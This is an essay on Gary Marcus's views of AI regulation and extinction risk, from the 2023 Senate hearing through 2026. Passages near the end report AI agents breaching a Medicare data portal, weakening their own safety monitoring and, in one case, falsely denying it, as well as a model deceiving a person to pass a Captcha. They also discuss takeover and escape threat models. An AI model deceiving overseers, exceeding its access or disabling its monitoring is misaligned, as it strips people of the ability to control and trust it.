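Blumenthal read an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus later said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal let Altman reply. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways, but he did not mention extinction.

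Marcus also questioned OpenAI's independence. He quoted its founding promise to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said that seven years later it was "largely beholden to Microsoft". He told Booker that Microsoft's decision to keep Sydney online had pushed him into policy work. He said that even if Altman meant well, other people could buy companies like OpenAI and "do what they like with them".

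Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said it might slow American companies and let China get ahead, or burden start-ups with rules that only a company like OpenAI could afford to follow. Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. He feared rules that looked strict but mostly kept small competitors out.

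The Republican Josh Hawley thought regulatory capture so likely that he preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but said they could take a decade and that existing law had no good way to deal with mass-produced misinformation. By June, capture was his main worry. In *Two models of AI oversight*, he called for scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society to be present whenever governments met technology executives.

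Marcus and Altman got on well on other matters. Before the hearing began, Altman told Marcus that he supported an international agency. Marcus replied that he should tell the Senate, and was amazed when Altman did. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, then told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". In June Marcus still thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but wrote that this did not matter because Microsoft could make its own decisions.

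### Restating the pause letter

Hawley described the pause letter as a call for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus corrected him, saying that the letter covered only systems like GPT-5 and supported research on trustworthy AI. Hawley asked whether Marcus endorsed the moratorium. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that the focus should be on a moratorium on deployment "until we have good safety cases". He said of training GPT-5, "I don't know that we need to pause that particular project".

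Marcus, under oath, declined to endorse the letter's central demand when a senator asked him about it. His answer was consistent with what he had written in April, and it gave Hawley a clearer policy to consider. But it also supports a fair criticism of open letters, that nobody can tell from a signature what the signer wants.

Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he wanted safety standards and audits instead of the fixed-length pause the letter called for. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal worried that foreign adversaries would continue during a pause, and Marcus answered that the United States could continue research while limiting mass release. Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems.

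Towards the end, Blumenthal asked which uses of AI needed especially strict rules. Marcus named medical and psychiatric advice and internet access, then said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". He did not think AI had reached that point, but wanted people to plan for machines with "a larger footprint on the world". Altman thought it was right to have spent most of the hearing on current risks, but he also asked for more attention to future ones.

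Altman's earlier remark about superhuman intelligence gave him more reason than Marcus to raise the subject of extinction, but Kennedy made the most vivid mention of it when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. The subcommittee returned to long-term risk on 25 July, when it heard from Stuart Russell. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he asked how people could keep power forever over machines that would eventually become more powerful than they were.

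### What became of the proposals

The day after the hearing, Marcus told Bloomberg Television that he had seen "a lot of seriousness on the part of the senators", as quoted in ITPro Today's *AI leader sees rare chance Congress wins regulation*. Later that year, in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, he welcomed a statement by Bengio, Hinton and others who wanted safety reviews before release, audits, licensing and international governance. He could now point to prominent scientists who supported much of his plan, though they were more worried than he was about superintelligence.

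Congress did not enact it. By September 2024, when he published his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus was urging the public to fight back, Hendrix reported. Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, before the Commerce Committee, whose Republican chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove barriers to AI. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman called requirements for developers to vet their systems before release "disastrous".

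That answer is hard to reconcile with 2023, when Altman asked for a licensing agency and tests that a model must pass before deployment. But Cruz had asked him about a heavy-handed, European-style approval process, and Altman had already warned in 2023 that regulation might help China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quotes him telling another senator that "some policy is good" but that it could easily go too far. Yet he was lukewarm even about voluntary-sounding measures. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records that when the witnesses were asked whether the industry needed the national standards institute to support the development of standards, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," while the other three said yes.

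A week later, Marcus wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that "almost none of what was discussed that day has come to fruition". The United States had no national AI agency, there was no working international one, and Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from passing their own rules. At the 2023 hearing, Graham, a Republican, had pressed all three witnesses to accept a licensing agency. Marcus also believed that AI-driven scams and discrimination in hiring had grown, though he gave no figures. He wrote of Altman's support for regulation, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have."

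## Why Marcus kept his distance from the extinction warning

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The pause letter had included a threshold, a minimum length for the pause and a list of policies, but the new statement proposed no specific policy. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, warned readers that the quoted text was the entire statement, not an excerpt.

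The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately brief. It explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organizers wanted everyone to see how many others shared that concern.

More than 350 people signed the warning, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Altman signed two weeks after Marcus had complained to senators that Altman never named his worst fear. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. No leader from Meta did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center confirmed each name by email or personal contact, and so avoided the fake signatures that pranksters had added to the pause letter. Some signatories came from well outside AI safety, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben,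 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and Marian Rogers Croak, a vice-president at Google's center for responsible AI.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that governments should confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use. Marcus had been saying something similar since March. But the statement itself mentioned no present harm, and far more people read the statement than the press release.

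### The AFP interview

Marcus did not sign the extinction warning. In an AFP interview published on 4 June, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), he said he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were "not that concrete". He saw a more general problem in AI systems "that we don't have very good control over", which he said posed many risks, though maybe not literally existential ones.

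In the version printed by the Taipei Times, Marcus also asked signatories who were trying to build AGI "why are you working on this at all?" if they really believed in an existential risk. Jammot reported that Marcus had not signed, but did not say why or whether anyone had asked him to.

Marcus's question is fair to ask of Altman. The usual answer is that someone will build AGI anyway, so it had better be someone careful, but that belief also serves the interests of anyone building it. The question does not apply to Hinton, who had just left Google, or to Bengio and Russell, who worked at universities. A warning can also be correct even if the person giving it is insincere.

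### Mediocre AI risk

Marcus had explained the thinking behind these remarks in the week of the pause letter. He had just drawn attention on Twitter to Hinton's fears, and people who knew him as a critic of LLMs wondered whether he had changed his mind. He replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he had not, and that LLMs still had little to do with AGI. But he argued that a machine does not need superintelligence to do serious damage. He called the nearer danger "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed.

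Marcus argued that how much harm someone can do often depends more on the power they have access to than on how clever they are. He gave the example of "a single idiot with the nuclear codes" and pointed out that people of ordinary ability have caused all kinds of disasters.

Marcus used "widely deployed" to mean both how many people use a system and how much of the world it can act on. He said companies were giving unreliable systems this reach. The start-up Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool, although the models still made things up. OpenAI had observed a model trick a person into solving a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

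Criminals and terrorists could then exploit these systems. Marcus based this on a new report from Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol expected LLMs to make phishing faster and more convincing, help criminals imitate particular people's writing styles, and help terrorists gather information and spread propaganda.

Events could escalate from there. Terrorism combined with mass propaganda might lead to nuclear war, or someone might release a pathogen worse than Covid-19. Marcus gave AFP another example, in which someone uses AI to wreck the markets, people wrongly blame the Russians, and the confrontation grows into a war. Any of these events could kill very many people without ending humanity.

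The early steps in Marcus's route to nuclear war rest on things that companies and police could already observe in March 2023. The last step is speculation, and Marcus admitted that he had "no earthly idea" how likely it was. His scenario is not much more concrete than the extinction scenarios he found inadequate, but it has the advantage of requiring only existing weapons and a convincing lie rather than a new kind of machine.

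The Captcha example partly works against Marcus, because the model got past a barrier by persuading a human to help. A capable system can gain access it wasn't given, which is why people in AI safety expect a very capable machine to end up with more power than anyone meant to give it. Marcus treated intelligence and power as largely separate, which is a safer assumption for mediocre systems than for very good ones.

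In the same essay, he conceded that the chance of doom was "not 0%", although he called the 1% he had suggested on Twitter just a thought experiment. He thought Hinton's phrase "it's not inconceivable" applied to some of Yudkowsky's long-term scenarios as well as his own short-term ones. He also wanted people to treat LLMs as a "dress rehearsal" for machines that might be even harder to control.

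### Extinction or catastrophe

If a disaster could kill a billion people, it may seem pedantic to ask whether it could kill all eight billion. Outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and limits on what AI systems can access would help against either disaster. Some critics of the extinction statement also wanted to plan for both. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, called for institutions that reduce existing risks and better prepare people for new ones. It also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted godlike AI to be built.

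But the two dangers call for some different precautions. The review Marcus wanted before mass release might catch a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, though it would come too late to stop a machine that got out of control while its developers were still testing it, which is a central fear in AI safety. Guarding against extinction therefore requires rules for development as well as release.

Marcus's point about concreteness is weak evidence of safety. Being unable to describe how a much more intelligent opponent would win is little reason to expect it to lose. Hendrycks compared the risk to pandemics, which he said the public had not been thinking about before Covid-19. The comparison is weaker than he thinks, because pandemics had happened many times and specialists had studied them for decades, while there is no comparable record for rogue machines.

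So the risk is unknown, which is different from low. A December 2025 Lawfare article made this point about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that AI would cause human extinction. Their argument depends on how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled these questions, and neither had Marcus in 2023.

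### Signing one text and not the other

In April Marcus had scolded AI ethicists for rejecting the pause letter over its emphasis. There is a good case that he did not do the same thing when he kept his distance from the extinction statement in May. The pause letter asked developers to make existing systems more trustworthy, so people could support that part even if they regretted the rest. The extinction statement made a single claim, so someone who doubted it had nothing else to endorse.

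Marcus had, however, signed the pause letter without believing everything in it. He could easily have signed the extinction statement too if he had read it as generously. It did not say that extinction was likely or near, and a chance of "not 0%" might be enough to justify making the risk a priority.

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March, Marcus resisted ranking one danger above another and said that criticizing people for focusing on the "wrong risks" wasn't helping anybody. He resisted such a ranking again in April with his cancer analogy. Yet in June, in Jammot's paraphrase, he said society should pay attention to real dangers instead of far-fetched scenarios in which no one survives. He could decline to sign the extinction warning without contradicting his March essay, but the June remark is hard to reconcile with it.

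### "At least for now"

Marcus was relatively calm about extinction partly because of when he expected advanced AI to arrive. At the Senate hearing, he guessed that AGI might be 50 years away and that machines able to improve themselves might be two to 20 years away.

The first guess, 50 years, now looks much too long. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who had signed the extinction statement, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg works for a company that is trying to build AGI, and "Minimal AGI" is a low bar. But even without his forecast, 50 years is hard to defend, because current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed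 to prove for over a century.

AI models are still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

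Those weaknesses matter for self-improvement. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so it is already helping to build its successors. Epoch's results suggest that people must still supply much of the judgement. Marcus's range of two to 20 years is consistent with this, but a range that wide was unlikely to be proved wrong quickly.

Marcus's old opponents expected faster progress than he did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Its researchers also believe that building such AI this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Events since 2023 have made the timing more plausible, but they have provided much less evidence that the machines would kill everyone,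 and most of Marcus's doubts are now about that claim.

### Agents with access

His warning about access has held up better. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. In June one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

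OpenAI's report about its agents fits Marcus's 2023 warning about software that companies connect to the world and cannot properly control. But he had pictured mediocre systems, and the agents of 2026 are far more capable than the chatbots he was writing about. He had also thought mainly of criminals misusing AI, whereas OpenAI was reporting what its agents had done themselves.

Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

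People in AI ethics worry about privacy problems like the Medicare breach, and people in AI safety commonly fear agents that weaken their own supervision. Neither problem came close to causing human extinction, but together they are better evidence for treating current AI as a "dress rehearsal" than anything Marcus could cite in 2023.

### What Marcus has said since

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, who thought doom was likely. Marcus recalled in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that at the time he thought catastrophe likely but doom "vanishingly unlikely". He reasoned that humans are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are very resourceful, so killing everyone would be much harder than killing many people. This is a better argument than the one he gave AFP, because it offers a positive reason to doubt extinction.

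Two months later Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%", because of Elon Musk. At the launch of Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Grok had been producing antisemitic and sexually violent text for days, and xAI had failed to stop it. Meanwhile, the US Defense Department had begun using Grok. Marcus feared what might happen if a reckless person with global influence put poorly controlled AI into a worldwide fleet of robots. The AI in this scenario was "not necessarily very smart", so he was extending his old argument about power and access rather than adopting the fear of superintelligence.

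Even so, with about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 240 million deaths, not counting future generations. On that estimate, AI clearly belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war, as the extinction statement had said. Marcus called for liability, audits and international treaties, but wrote that he was "still betting on Team Human".

Marcus's 3% figure deserves some suspicion. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall complained that AI insiders assign probabilities to things they have no framework for estimating. Marshall was largely siding with Marcus, but his complaint applies to Marcus's figure as well.

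When Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, one admirer called it the most important book of the decade, while The New York Times likened it to Scientology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss," and placed the truth somewhere between those two views.

The following month the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* named Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak among the signatories but did not mention Marcus. It is unclear whether he signed. The institute reported almost 65,000 signatures that month, so his absence from the article is only weak evidence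 that he did not.

Marcus returned to the subject in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the odds above 10% within the next decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus had asked in 2023 why people with such views were working on AI at all, and that question had become much harder to avoid.

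In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) at first gave Coxon a mixed review. He thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would soon do and said too little about current harms, but he found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the laboratories plausible.

A day later he was much harsher about the wider movement. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually, but said he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how they would kill all humans. He thought the people he called "Doomers" knew nothing about how wars work. In his view, a decade of their warnings had mostly made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each warning. He listed the pause letter, which he had signed, among the Doomers' publicity successes.

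Apart from the rise in July 2025, his view of extinction has changed fairly little. He still thinks it unlikely and worries more about people misusing AI. But his view of the warnings has changed a great deal. In 2023 he told critics that there was "enough risk to go around" and dismissed the charge that the pause letter flattered the companies. By 2026 he was making that charge himself, in stronger terms than Narayanan and Kapoor had used. He offered no evidence that the warnings had caused the investment, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues had found little in 2025.
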